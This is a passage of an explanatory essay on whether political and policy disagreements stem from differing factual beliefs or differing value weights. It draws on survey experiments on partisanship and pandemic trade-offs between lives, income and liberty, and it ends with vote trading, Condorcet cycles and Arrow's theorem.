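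Factual beliefs can also influence people's views even when the correlation between the two is low. Suppose half of economists support unions more if they think unions raise wages a lot, because they want workers to have a larger share of income. The other half support unions less if they think this, because they believe high union wages distort the economy. Every economist's support would then depend on their estimate of the wage effect, but the correlation between estimates and support across the whole group could be zero. This can't explain the minimum-wage result, since hardly anyone wants teenagers to lose their jobs.

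The survey's questions on unions come close to testing whether economists who agree on a fact also agree on policy. The best-studied fact in the debate is how much unions raise wages. The labour economist H. Gregg Lewis had spent years reconciling studies of it, and half of the respondents gave an estimate between 10 and 15 percent. Respondents still disagreed about whether to make it easier to form a union, with the middle half of their answers running from 24 to 65 on the 100-point scale. They also disagreed about whether unions make companies more productive, so the remaining dispute was not purely about values.

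### Shared goals and the conditional survey

Some political scientists defend a version of Friedman's view about the general public. They argue that on the issues people consider most important, most citizens want the same ends and disagree about which policies would achieve them. People often miss this because their own factual beliefs seem self-evident. If a voter thinks it obvious that a policy helps the poor, she may conclude that anyone who opposes it doesn't care about the poor.

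Researchers can test this with a conditional survey, in which they ask people whether they would still support a policy if they believed it had specific bad consequences. In one such survey, about a third of respondents shifted their stated position, but about a third of those with the strongest initial views became more committed to them. The hypothetical may have provoked them into defending their side, or they may have been objecting to judging the policy by its consequences at all, as someone who accepts Nozick's side constraints would.

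The third who shifted show that beliefs about consequences matter to many people, but not that these beliefs cause the disagreement. Two voters who disagree might both abandon their positions if the facts were bad enough, yet hold the same beliefs about the actual facts. To explain their disagreement by facts, a researcher has to show that they have different beliefs about those facts.

Voters who keep their preference after learning new facts aren't necessarily ignoring consequences either. In the running example, policy A scores 9, 5 and 4 on health, prosperity and liberty, and B scores 6, 7 and 8. Two voters who give health weights of 0.6 and 0.9, and split the remaining weight equally between prosperity and liberty, both prefer A. If they learn that A's health score is really 7 and both fully account for the change, the first switches to B, by 6.6 to 6.0, and the second stays with A,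 by about 6.8 to 6.2.

The claim that citizens share the same ends also does not account for how much weight they give each one. People who share ends agree on criteria, and Robert and Zeckhauser expected that when people agree on criteria, they most often disagree about the weights.

The claim is also less plausible outside economics. UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn’t New* describes research by the economists Klaus Desmet, Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and Romain Wacziarg, who find deep divisions among Americans on moral, religious and social values. These divisions have been fairly steady for 40 years, but they now line up more closely with political divisions.

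### Disputes about both at once

People can disagree about both facts and weights, so asking which of the two a dispute is about may not have a single answer. Suppose Ann gives health a weight of 0.6 and believes that A's health score is 9, while Ben weights all three criteria equally and believes that A's health score is 7. They agree on every other score. Ann supports A and Ben supports B.

| | If A's health score is 9 | If A's health score is 7 |
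|---|---|---|
| Ann (health weight 0.6) | A wins by 0.6 | B wins by 0.6 |
| Ben (equal weights) | B wins by 1.0 | B wins by 1.7 |

If a study shows that Ben is right about the score, Ann will change her mind and the dispute will end. If it shows that Ann is right, Ben will still prefer B. So whether research can end their argument depends on what it finds, and nobody can tell in advance whether the dispute is fundamentally about facts.

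People in real disputes rarely list their scores and weights separately. Peter gives the example of protesters who demand faster action on climate change. We can't tell from the demand alone whether their opponents read the evidence on climate trends differently or weigh the burdens of climate change and of climate policy differently.

Voters also confuse the two kinds of claim. Democrats and Republicans in the United States often call an opinion a fact when they agree with it. They do this less if they can first say whether they agree, which suggests that some were using "fact" to express agreement. Reichman University's *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes these voters as less partisan than they seem, but no more accurate.

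### How values and group conflict change beliefs

Disagreements about facts are harder to separate from disagreements about weights if people's values influence their factual beliefs. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) tested whether thinking about values changes what people believe. In January 2020 they ran an online experiment on migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage with a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans.

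The main comparison involved 760 of these people. Half reported only their factual beliefs on the six topics. The other half first said how far they agreed with moral statements on the same topics, then reported their factual beliefs. Neither group received any new information.

Across the whole sample, average beliefs in the two groups were almost identical because opposite shifts on the left and right largely cancelled out. People who had just thought about their values gave answers closer to the average beliefs of their own political side. The experiment measures only the extra shift that a reminder produces. If values had already shaped people's beliefs before the survey, the full influence of values would be larger.

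Barron and colleagues found no such effect from money. They told another group in advance about a chance to donate to charities working on the same issues. Participants did not persuade themselves that the problems were small so they could keep their money, nor did they adjust their beliefs to persuade others to donate. This makes it less likely that people were answering carelessly or saying whatever suited them.

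A larger experiment produced a similar result by reminding people of groups they found threatening. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) asked 12,960 Americans about ten issues. Four were factual, such as whether income inequality had grown and how often immigrants commit crimes, and six concerned policy. Before answering, some participants chose which group people like them found most threatening, from a list that included trade union activists and billionaires who evade taxes. Others chose from a list of cultural opponents, and a control group was asked about threatening animals.

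Thinking about a social enemy increased disagreement between the opposing groups by 8 to 35 percent, depending on the issue. It did so for facts as well as policies, even though nobody had learned anything new. In the researchers' model, a person's belief about an economic issue has two parts:

belief = general economic outlook + what is particular to the issue

The second part includes what a person knows about the particular issue. Someone may trust markets in general and still know that inequality has risen. When economic conflict is on her mind, she moves towards the typical view of her side and gives less weight to what she knows. Gennaioli and colleagues warn that unbiased information may therefore fail to correct people's beliefs while the conflict remains prominent.

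These experiments complicate the evidence for Friedman's view. If a survey finds that a policy's opponents expect worse results than its supporters do, those expectations may explain the disagreement. But people may also have adopted those expectations because of their values or their side. This seems to have happened only a little among the economists of 1996, since the median correlation between values and estimates was 0.18 in one group and 0.15 in the other.

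### Cheering for a party

Most Americans think political disagreement extends to facts. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 9,482 adults, eight in ten said Republican and Democratic voters not only disagree about plans and policies but also cannot agree on basic facts (Shearer, 2025, *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*). In 2016, 81 percent said much the same about supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Of those who saw such a divide in 2025, 67 percent said a major reason was that voters interpret the same information differently, and 53 percent said a major reason was that the two sides get different information.

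The Pew question measures what people think about other voters, and those voters may agree more than it appears. The philosopher Michael Hannon argues in *Disagreement or Badmouthing?* that many statements that sound like factual claims are ways of cheering for one's own side or insulting the other. His clearest example is a survey that showed nearly 700 Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Trump's in 2017. Trump's crowd was plainly smaller, but Trump supporters were seven times as likely as Clinton voters to say that it had more people, and 26 percent of Trump supporters with college degrees said so. They probably didn't all misjudge the photographs.

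One way to detect such answers is to pay people for accuracy. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, did this with questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually differ. Hannon reports that small payments reduced the gap by at least 60 percent. When people could also earn a smaller amount for admitting that they did not know, the gap fell by 80 to 100 percent, which suggests that some partisans had been guessing in their party's favour. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found that payment also narrowed the gap on questions about the economy.

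Later evidence points to a much smaller effect. A reanalysis of 44 American studies found that payments, appeals for honesty and several other methods reduced the gap between the parties by about a quarter on average, from about 19 percent of the answer scale to 14. Payments reduced it by about a third.

Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes a more recent experiment by the political scientist Matthew Graham. After Trump's return to office, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict economic figures that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look up the answers. Some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without this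 bonus and 0.38 more positive with it. This difference was not statistically significant, although people who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions. Graham concludes that the partisan gap mostly reflected what people really believed.

Hannon does not claim that most political disagreement is insincere. The evidence supports a modest version of his argument, in which surveys overstate factual disagreement but some of it is real. Paying people for accurate answers may also change their answers by making them think harder, in which case their unpaid answers were biased but not dishonest. That would matter for politics, because nobody pays voters to be accurate.

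The reanalysis also gives a reason to doubt Americans' gloomy view of one another. Even without any treatment, the average Democrat's answers and the average Republican's had a correlation of 0.81 across 242 questions, which researchers had chosen because they suspected partisan bias. Questions that got high answers from one party's voters tended to get high answers from the other's, though one party's answers could still be consistently higher.

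If partisans secretly agreed on all the facts, Friedman's explanation would be hard to defend, because they would still support different policies. But they would not necessarily be giving outcomes different weights. Hannon thinks many voters support a party because people like them belong to it, much as others support a basketball team. He cites an experiment in which Democrats approved of a harsh welfare programme when told that their party backed it, and of a generous one when told that their party backed that instead. Republicans did the same, and participants insisted that they were judging the programmes on their merits.

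Party loyalty may shape people's stated values too. In the Niskanen Center interview *How political values and social influence drive polarization*, a researcher argues that Democrats say they value equality, and Republicans moral traditionalism, because their parties expect them to. If so, a close match between values and policy views does not show that the values came first. Fuchs and colleagues found that knowing an economist's party added almost nothing to predicting her policy views once they knew her values, but this finding can't show where her values came from.

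### Whether voters respond to policy analysis

Still, evidence does change some minds. In *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, Jacobsen asked Americans to choose between two policies in each of several areas, including health, housing and the environment. Some participants also heard that research had found one of the two more cost-effective. Jacobsen randomly varied whether this research was attributed to a nonpartisan, liberal or conservative organisation.

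| Source of the research | Share choosing the more cost-effective policy |
|---|---|
| No research mentioned | 43% |
| Conservative organisation | 47% |
| Liberal organisation | 49% |
| Nonpartisan organisation | 55% |

People tended to ignore partisan research from the other side and listen mainly to their own experts, so this research had less effect and could drive the two sides further apart. Moderates responded most strongly to the research.

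Even when given nonpartisan research, 45 percent of participants chose the less cost-effective policy. Some may have distrusted a one-line summary, while others may have cared about something other than cost. Jacobsen also notes that participants came from an online labour market and chose immediately after reading the information, whereas real voters may have forgotten it by election day. Earlier studies had mixed results. In one, correcting people's false beliefs about American welfare programmes did not change their support for those programmes. In another, information about inequality barely changed views on redistribution, except on the estate tax.

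Noray, Noray and Zhu (2025), in *Political Polarization*, registered a study that may test more directly whether political disagreements come from fundamental values or from beliefs about what policies do. They planned a preliminary survey of 500 people and a main survey of 1,000, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Participants would say whether they agree with statements of value and predict how the other party's supporters will answer. They would also say which advantages and disadvantages they think a policy has, and whether they would change their position if they knew for certain that they were wrong. This would fill the main gap in the earlier conditional survey by recording what each side believes as well as how it would react.

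In a follow-up with the same title, Noray, Noray and Zhu (2026) planned to recruit 2,000 people between 24 and 26 June 2026 and focus on the value each participant considers most important. Neither registration includes results, and both list 31 December 2026 as the end date.

The planned measure of shared values is the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who agree with each statement. If 90 percent of each party agrees that everyone should have equal opportunities, the difference is zero. But one party might accept much higher taxes to achieve this and the other almost no increase, and the measure would still show no disagreement.

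## How people traded health, income and liberty in the pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers in several countries tried to measure how much weight people gave to lives, income and freedom. They told people what each policy would do and asked them to choose between policies. If people accept the stated outcomes, any remaining disagreement should come from differences in those weights, but many seem to have kept some of their own beliefs about what the policies would do.

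### Recovering trade-off rates from choices

In a choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical policies that differ in several ways at once. Researchers use these choices to work out how much money people think a life is worth, without asking them directly.

Belle and Cantarelli (2022), in *Your Money, Your Life, or Your Freedom?*, gave four such choices to each of 1,500 Italian adults in late April and early May 2020. Each policy combined a share of deaths avoided in the respondent's region, a length of lockdown and a loss of the respondent's own monthly income. The standard model gives every policy a score V, much like the weighted totals of policies A and B, and assumes that

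probability of choosing policy 1 over policy 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

A computer then finds the effects on V that best fit the choices people made.

| Change from the middle level | Effect on V |
|---|---|
| 25% of deaths avoided instead of 50% | −0.38 |
| 75% of deaths avoided instead of 50% | +0.37 |
| One month of lockdown instead of two | +0.02 |
| Three months of lockdown instead of two | −0.08 |
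| 25% of income lost instead of 50% | +0.46 |
| 75% of income lost instead of 50% | −0.75 |

Suppose one policy avoids 75 percent of deaths but costs 75 percent of income, while another is at the middle level on both. Their scores are −0.38 and 0, so the model predicts that 41 percent of people will choose the first. Dividing the effect of saving income by the effect of avoiding deaths (0.46/0.37) shows that people valued saving one percentage point of income as much as avoiding 1.24 percentage points of deaths. When both outcomes got worse, the ratio rose to 1.97.

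### Did Italians value money over lives?

Belle and Cantarelli's experiment doesn't support their conclusion that Italians valued income more than lives, because a percentage of someone's salary and a percentage of a region's deaths can't be measured on a common scale. The results were about the same in badly hit and lightly hit regions, even though a quarter of the deaths is far more people in a badly hit one. Respondents may have been comparing percentages without thinking much about how many people they stood for. The ratio of 1.24 could also be due to chance, although the ratio of 1.97 is unlikely to be.

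*Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Portuguese experiment with 2,191 responses, reached the opposite conclusion, that people strongly preferred avoiding deaths. But its trade-off rate was fairly similar. On average, respondents would give up 30 percent of their income instead of 10 percent to avoid about 47 deaths a day over six months, or about 8,500 deaths in total. The worst outcome in the experiment was 250 deaths a day, so they would give up 20 points of income to avoid about 19 percent of the worst-case deaths, or roughly one point for each percent. They would accept a strict lockdown instead of mild restrictions to avoid about 24 deaths a day, so on average they minded the stricter rules about half as much as the extra loss of income.

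The range of outcomes in a survey can also make one good look more important than another. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Mühlbacher, Sadler and Jordan, 2022) surveyed 3,006 Germans in late 2020 and found that loss of income had the largest influence on their choices. But the income losses went up to between 75 and 100 percent, while deaths rose by at most 20 to 30 percent. At the small end of both scales, 800 extra deaths lowered a policy's score by 0.48, while a 10 percent loss of income lowered it by only 0.25. The average respondent would therefore have given up a tenth of their income to prevent those deaths.

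Restrictions on liberty had little influence on people's choices in the Italian and German experiments. This is weak evidence that people don't care about liberty, since the Italian lockdowns differed by only a month or two. German participants also accepted short restrictions more readily than long ones, and their preferences varied widely.

### Four groups of Americans

In *Willingness to Accept Trade Offs Among COVID 19 Cases Social Distancing Restrictions*, Reed, Gonzalez and Johnson looked for groups of people who made similar choices, because an average can hide groups that want opposite things. In May 2020, 5,953 American adults each made ten choices between scenarios. Each scenario described what share of the population would catch the virus by the end of the year, when non-essential businesses would reopen, how many households would fall into poverty and how long the economy would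 take to recover.

| Group | Share | What they would trade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk minimisers | 36% | Would accept almost no extra infections for any economic gain |
| Waiters | 26% | Wanted businesses closed until October, but would accept 6 points more infections to avoid a 4-point rise in poverty |
| Pro-business | 25% | Would accept 16 points more infections for recovery in two years instead of three |
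| Openers | 13% | Would accept more than 20 points more infections to reopen in May instead of July |

Democrats and Republicans were surprisingly similar in the trade-offs they made. About 44 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans were risk minimisers, compared with 27 percent of independents. Polls at the time showed the two parties far apart on social distancing, so Reed and colleagues suggest that Democrats and Republicans differed more in what they expected the policies to do than in what they were willing to give up. This is some of the best evidence for Friedman's view of policy disputes.

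But people told the same infection rate can still hold different beliefs about infection. Someone who thinks the virus is mild, or that she can avoid catching it, will accept a higher rate than someone who fears dying of it, even if they value health equally. Some people who favored reopening may have expected to protect themselves. Those who favored waiting may have hoped that a treatment would bring infections below the stated number.

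The similarity between the parties had disappeared by 2024. Murray-Watson, Ekanayake-Weber and colleagues ran choice experiments with about 5,000 American adults between May and December 2024 for *Acceptability of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions to Prevent the Risk of COVID-19 Infection* (2026). Democrats accepted every measure however few infections it prevented, except closing schools without remote learning, which they would accept only if it prevented about 50 infections per 100 people in a month. Republicans and independents rejected every measure.

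For each measure, the researchers calculated the smallest reduction in infections that would make it acceptable:

required reduction = loss of value from the measure / loss of value from one more infection per 100 people

Among Republicans and independents, more infections did not make a scenario less attractive, so this ratio had no meaningful value. They may have been indifferent to infections, or they may have thought that infections no longer did much harm. The survey did not measure how dangerous they considered the virus.

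Respondents may have ignored what the survey told them about the danger. Their answers barely changed between a version in which 5 in 100 infected people would need hospital care and one in which a vaccine was available and 1 in 100 would. The scenarios also left out economic losses, which Reed and colleagues had stated, so respondents could imagine very different costs of closing businesses. The parties' weights may have moved apart between 2020 and 2024, but Murray-Watson and colleagues can't show that they did.

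### The harms of lockdown

In *Pandemic Tradeoffs*, Conley, Piemonte and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to imagine being a medical policymaker who could prevent either Covid deaths or other harms that lockdowns may have caused, but not both. The University of Michigan's *Americans prioritized preventing lockdown harms over COVID-19 deaths* (2025) gives the results from more than 1,000 people. Three quarters would prevent child abuse rather than Covid deaths, 66 percent would prevent domestic violence, and 55 percent would prevent deaths from economic decline. When the choice was between Covid deaths and all three harms together, 90 percent chose to prevent the three harms.

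These percentages show which harms people regard as worse, but not how much of one harm they would accept to prevent another. Someone who would accept one more Covid death to protect a hundred children from abuse might not accept a hundred deaths to protect one child. The choice also assumes that ending a lockdown would prevent the other harms. Voters who agreed with the survey's majority could still have disagreed about lockdowns if they had different beliefs about how much abuse lockdowns caused.

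### Vaccinated and unvaccinated Germans

In September 2021, when vaccines were available, Hartmann, Humphreys and colleagues (2023), in *Trading Liberties*, asked 10,525 Germans to choose between policies while varying three things:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the pandemic | 150 weekly infections per 100,000 people, intensive care 80% full | 300 infections, 90% full | 800 infections, 100% full |
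| Strictness | Masks | Also limits on social events | Also broader limits on movement |
| Who must obey | Everyone except the vaccinated, recovered or tested | Everyone except the vaccinated or recovered | Everyone |

To find the strictness people liked best, they fitted a model in which support can rise and then fall as rules get stricter. For strictness alone, it comes to

support = a + qs + kcs − rs²

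where s is strictness and c is severity. If r is positive, support peaks at s = (q + kc)/(2r). When k is positive, people want stricter rules as the pandemic gets worse, even though q, k and r, which represent their preferences, stay the same. A voter who opposed a lockdown in a mild wave and supported one in a severe wave had not necessarily changed her values.

On a scale from 0 (low strictness) through 1 (middle) to 2 (high), the sample's overall ideal rose from about 0.5 in the mildest scenario to about 1.5 in the worst. Even in the worst scenario, only about 40 percent preferred the strictest rules to the middle ones. The unvaccinated minority wanted the loosest rules and the most exemptions at every level of severity.

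One explanation is that the unvaccinated gave liberty more weight. Some may have given it lexical priority over health, or treated it as a side constraint, in which case no number of infections would have changed their answer. But the group became somewhat more tolerant of strict rules as the pandemic got worse, so they can't all have treated liberty as absolute.

Beliefs about the facts could produce the same pattern. Hartmann and colleagues told people how many infections there were and how full the hospitals would be, but not how many lives each rule would save. Someone who thought the rules did not work, or that officials exaggerated the danger, would reject them at every level of severity even if she gave health as much weight as anyone else.

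Self-interest probably explains much of the disagreement about exemptions. Vaccinated people were most supportive of rules that applied only to the unvaccinated. Unvaccinated people wanted an exemption for anyone with a negative test, which they could also qualify for. They would even accept somewhat stricter rules if these applied to everyone. Vaccinated people could defend their exemption by arguing that they were less likely to spread the virus, but they also benefited from it.

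Self-interest does less to explain the disagreement about strictness. The unvaccinated had less protection against severe illness, so their health stood to gain more from strict rules. But most of them had chosen not to be vaccinated, and the reasons for that choice, such as distrust of officials or a strong attachment to personal freedom, may also have turned them against the rules. The experiment randomly assigned the policies people saw but couldn't assign vaccination, so it can't separate the effect of being vaccinated from the effects of these attitudes.

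### Whether new facts changed people's minds

A more direct way to test the role of beliefs is to change them. Settele and Shupe (2020) did this in *Lives or Livelihoods?* with 8,861 Americans in April 2020. They described two similar cities in the influenza pandemic of 1918. One closed for a month and had 7 percent unemployment the following year, and the other closed for three months. Participants guessed the second city's unemployment rate. Half of them then learned that, according to recent research, it was 6 percent, so the longer shutdown was followed by lower unemployment. About 93 percent had guessed too high.

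People who did not receive this information wanted a shutdown of about four months on average. Those who received it wanted six days more and supported strict measures more strongly. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

Settele and Shupe also varied how deadly the virus was in the scenarios. A six-month shutdown reduced deaths from 3,253,000 to 100,000 in one version and from 542,000 to 17,000 in the other. The shutdown saved six times as many lives in the first version, but people who saw that version wanted it to last only four days longer. Some may have ignored the scenario and given the length they favoured in real life, in which case the true effect is larger. Others had chosen the maximum of six months and could not go higher.

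Democrats wanted a shutdown 24 days longer than Republicans with similar personal characteristics did. Settele and Shupe estimate that different beliefs about economic costs explain about a quarter of the gap between the parties. But giving everyone the same facts would not necessarily have closed even that part. The information about 1918 moved both parties by about the same amount, so the gap stayed about the same. Information narrows the gap only if it moves one side further than the other, for instance because that side starts with the larger error.

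A later experiment found larger effects. In *Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic*, Rothwell, Makridis and colleagues (2023) gave 5,009 American adults one of nine short pieces of news in December 2020. Support for in-person schooling was 15 percentage points higher among people who read that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended it than among people who read that infections had reached a record. For comparison, the gap between Republicans (72 percent in favour) and Democrats (54 percent) was 18 points. The 15 points measure the difference between reassuring and alarming news, so either piece of news alone may have changed opinion by less. A recommendation also includes a judgement about how to weigh schooling against infection. Rothwell and colleagues found few differences between the parties in how news affected policy views, so here too, shared information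 would mostly have moved both sides together.

### Fear and the willingness to give up rights

The largest study of liberty in the pandemic, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries. Respondents said how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights during a crisis like the pandemic to protect the health of society. At the start of the pandemic, 77 percent were willing on average, with country figures ranging from 42 percent in Japan to 83 percent in China.

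People who worried more about health were more willing to sacrifice their rights. To check whether worry was the cause, Alsan and colleagues used weekly changes in local Covid deaths, since people worried more when deaths rose. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in worry raised the share willing to sacrifice their rights by 10.5 percentage points. They also showed half of the participants in an experiment how an epidemic grows and can overwhelm hospitals. This raised worry by about an eighth of a standard deviation and willingness by about 2 points, which implies an effect of 16 points per standard deviation, with a wide margin of error.

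In Alsan and colleagues' model, a person gives up a right when their perceived risk R is greater than their threshold c. In the terms used for policies A and B, R is a belief and c depends partly on the weight the person gives to liberty. Frightening information could raise R, lower c or both, and the researchers don't try to separate the two effects.

Disadvantaged people were less willing to give up rights. Willingness was 14 points lower in the poorest quarter than in the richest, and 7 points lower among people without a college degree than among those with one. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although Covid hit Black communities harder. These differences remained when Alsan and colleagues compared people who were similarly worried about health, which suggests that the groups differed in how much health risk it would take for them to give up rights.

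Someone may have a higher threshold because she expects to lose more liberty, rather than because she gives it more weight. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were less willing to sacrifice rights, perhaps because they thought a government was more likely to abuse its emergency powers. People whose own party was in power were 4 points more willing, possibly because they trusted the government to give the powers back, a belief that later events can prove wrong.

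### How much better information could have achieved

Settele and Shupe provide the best available estimate of how much of the partisan dispute came from different beliefs. Their estimate is a quarter, but it covers only beliefs about economic costs. The parties also disagreed about how deadly the virus was and how well restrictions worked. If Reed and colleagues are right that Democrats and Republicans would have accepted similar trade-offs, different beliefs may have accounted for more than half of the partisan gap in the spring of 2020.

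Better information would probably have removed much less than that. People have to accept a fact before it can change their views, and their values and party loyalties can influence what they accept. Scientists were still uncertain about much of what voters needed to know. Settele and Shupe told participants afterwards that the 1918 influenza differed from Covid in important ways. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, used smartphone locations and 13,334 survey responses to follow Americans for ten months. The partisan gap in behaviour and beliefs persisted, even among people at high risk of dying, who had the strongest reason to get the facts right.

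To separate the weight people give each outcome from their beliefs about what a lockdown does, researchers would have to measure both in the same people. They could first ask what people expect a lockdown to do to deaths, jobs and their own health, and whether they expect the government to give up its new powers afterwards. They could then run a choice experiment that states all these outcomes in absolute numbers. It would help to leave out the names of the measures. *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, 2020) did this in the Netherlands, describing ways of ending the lockdown only by their effects, such as deaths and lost income, without saying whether schools would reopen. Researchers would also need to check that people believed the numbers, and vary them at random to see whether the choices changed.

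Suppose Maria supports a month of lockdown, which she expects to save 60,000 lives, and Paul opposes it. Paul might expect it to save 20,000 lives and support it only if it saved at least 40,000. Or he might agree with Maria's estimate but support it only if it saved at least 80,000. An ordinary poll would record the same answer from him in both cases. In the proposed study, he would accept a lockdown that saves 60,000 lives in the first case and reject it in the second. If he rejected it at every number of lives saved, and believed the numbers, more information about lives saved would not change his mind.

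## Reaching decisions when weights differ

Maria and Paul may never agree on how many lives saved would justify a month of lockdown, but their government still has to decide whether to impose one. Governments make such decisions constantly, and the losing side usually obeys without having changed its mind. The losing side needs a reason to accept the decision, which can be much easier to find than a proof that one set of weights is correct.

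### Advice that depends on the weights

An adviser can be useful without knowing which weights are right. Robert and Zeckhauser describe an ideal analyst who states the values behind each recommendation and, when asked, says what she would recommend under different values. In the running example, she might tell the government to choose A if health deserves more than half the total weight and B if it deserves less, assuming that prosperity and liberty share the rest equally. She would advise against C in either case. Ministers who disagree about the exact weights may still agree about the policy.

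Robert and Zeckhauser want every policy analysis to set out its scope, model, estimates, standing, criteria and weights under separate headings before it reports any results. They don't expect everyone to welcome this, since even a neutral analyst who faces slanted reports has a reason to slant her own the other way.

A minister may also want a single recommendation. Suppose most of the public gives health a weight of 0.6, while the adviser, after careful thought, weights all three criteria equally. The public's weights favour A and hers favour B. Schroeder (2020), in *Thinking about Values in Science*, distinguishes two standards for such cases. By an ethical standard, the adviser should use the best values she can find. By a political standard, she should use values that are legitimate in a democracy, even if she thinks they are mistaken, much as a judge applies a law she dislikes. Schroeder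 finds both standards in the work of the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the consequences of being wrong, but also that a "minority elite" should not impose its values on the public.

The political standard seems better for a government adviser. Her training helps her predict what A and B would do, but gives her no special authority over how much liberty is worth. She can still argue for B as a citizen. But if the public gave a minority's suffering no weight, an adviser who applied that weight would share responsibility for the result. She also has to decide whose values count as the public's. Schroeder notes that a stake in a decision doesn't by itself give anyone a right to make it. For example, international pesticide manufacturers have a stake in American environmental policy, but no claim to a vote on it.

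In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) doubts that advisers can separate facts from values well enough to give conditional advice. He imagines someone asking an expert whether there is time to cross the street before a truck arrives. To answer yes or no, the expert has to consider how likely a collision is and how bad it would be. The expert could give a probability instead, but scientists who build a model have already made many choices about which errors to tolerate, and the right choices depend on how people will use the results. A small risk that a belt buckle will break matters much more on a mountain than in a classroom. Winsberg concludes that nobody can write all these values down and hand them over. He and Stephanie Harvard suggest that modellers involve the people affected in choosing the methods.

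This is a good reason to distrust a report that claims to contain only facts, but varying the weights is still worthwhile. A's health score of 9 might depend on a decision to ignore weak evidence of side effects. If counting that evidence lowered the score to 7, B would win even with a weight of 0.6 on health. The adviser can report both results. She can't do this for every choice in a large model, so the minister still has to trust her judgement about which choices matter.

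### Trading votes

People who weight goods differently can sometimes both gain from the difference. Suppose one party gives health three quarters of the weight and liberty one quarter, and the other does the reverse. A health rule would raise the country's health score by 13 points out of 100 and lower its liberty score by 7. A liberty bill would raise liberty by 13 and lower health by 7. The health party values the rule at 0.75 × 13 − 0.25 × 7 = 8, and the liberty party values it at 0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 7 = −2. These values are reversed for the bill, so each party gains 6 if both measures pass.

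| | Health party | Liberty party |
|---|---|---|
| Health rule | +8 | −2 |
| Liberty bill | −2 | +8 |
| Both | +6 | +6 |

If each party can block what it dislikes, neither proposal passes alone, but passing both leaves each party 6 points better off by its own weights. Neither has to persuade the other, and nobody has to compare one party's points with the other's. Robert and Zeckhauser think people find such trades more easily once they know where they disagree. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that compromising a principle sounds wrong but "compromising between principles is all right".

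People outside the deal may lose from it. If a third group would lose 5 points from each proposal, it would lose 10 from the deal, and the group might have no votes to trade. The parties also have a reason to exaggerate their losses. If the liberty party claims that it would lose 9 points from the health rule, the deal appears to leave it worse off, and it can demand a further concession. Some people will refuse to trade at all, such as those who think the health rule violates a basic right.

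### Majority cycles

If the parties can't reach a bargain, they can vote. But when there are three or more options, a majority may prefer another option to whichever one wins. Suppose three voters accept the same scores for policies X, Y and Z, but each cares about only one good, and a different one from the others. If the scores lead the first voter to rank the policies X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

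| | Health | Prosperity | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The health voter ranks the policies X, Y, Z, the prosperity voter Y, Z, X, and the liberty voter Z, X, Y. X therefore beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

If the group votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. Starting with X against Y leads to Z, starting with Y against Z leads to X, and starting with X against Z leads to Y.

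One person can run into the same problem. If she prefers whichever policy does better on most of the three goods, she will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth May used this in 1954 to explain why a person's preferences sometimes form a cycle.

According to *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), researchers had found cycles in some large elections but had not studied them enough to say how common they are. Cycles may be more common in votes on policies that involve several goods than in elections, because voters can often place candidates on a single line from left to right.

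A group can also adopt a rule for breaking cycles. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* describes one that disregards the narrowest majority in each cycle. Suppose 40 voters care only about health, 25 about prosperity and 35 about liberty. X beats Y by 75 to 25, Y beats Z by 65 to 35, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. The rule disregards Z's victory over X, so X wins, although 60 voters prefer Z to X. With only three voters, one with each priority, all the majorities are the same size and the rule can't pick a winner.

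### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He looked for a procedure that would turn people's rankings into one ranking for the group and meet five conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher.
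4. No single person's preferences prevail in every case.
5. The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition. The Borda count, which gives options points for their place on each ballot, fails the fifth, because a voter can help her favourite beat its main rival by moving the rival from second place to last, even though her ballot ranks the favourite above the rival either way.

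Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure works for every possible set of rankings. It does not show that most votes produce cycles, that groups can't make reasonable decisions or that no weights are correct. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took it to show that government by the will of the people is an illusion.

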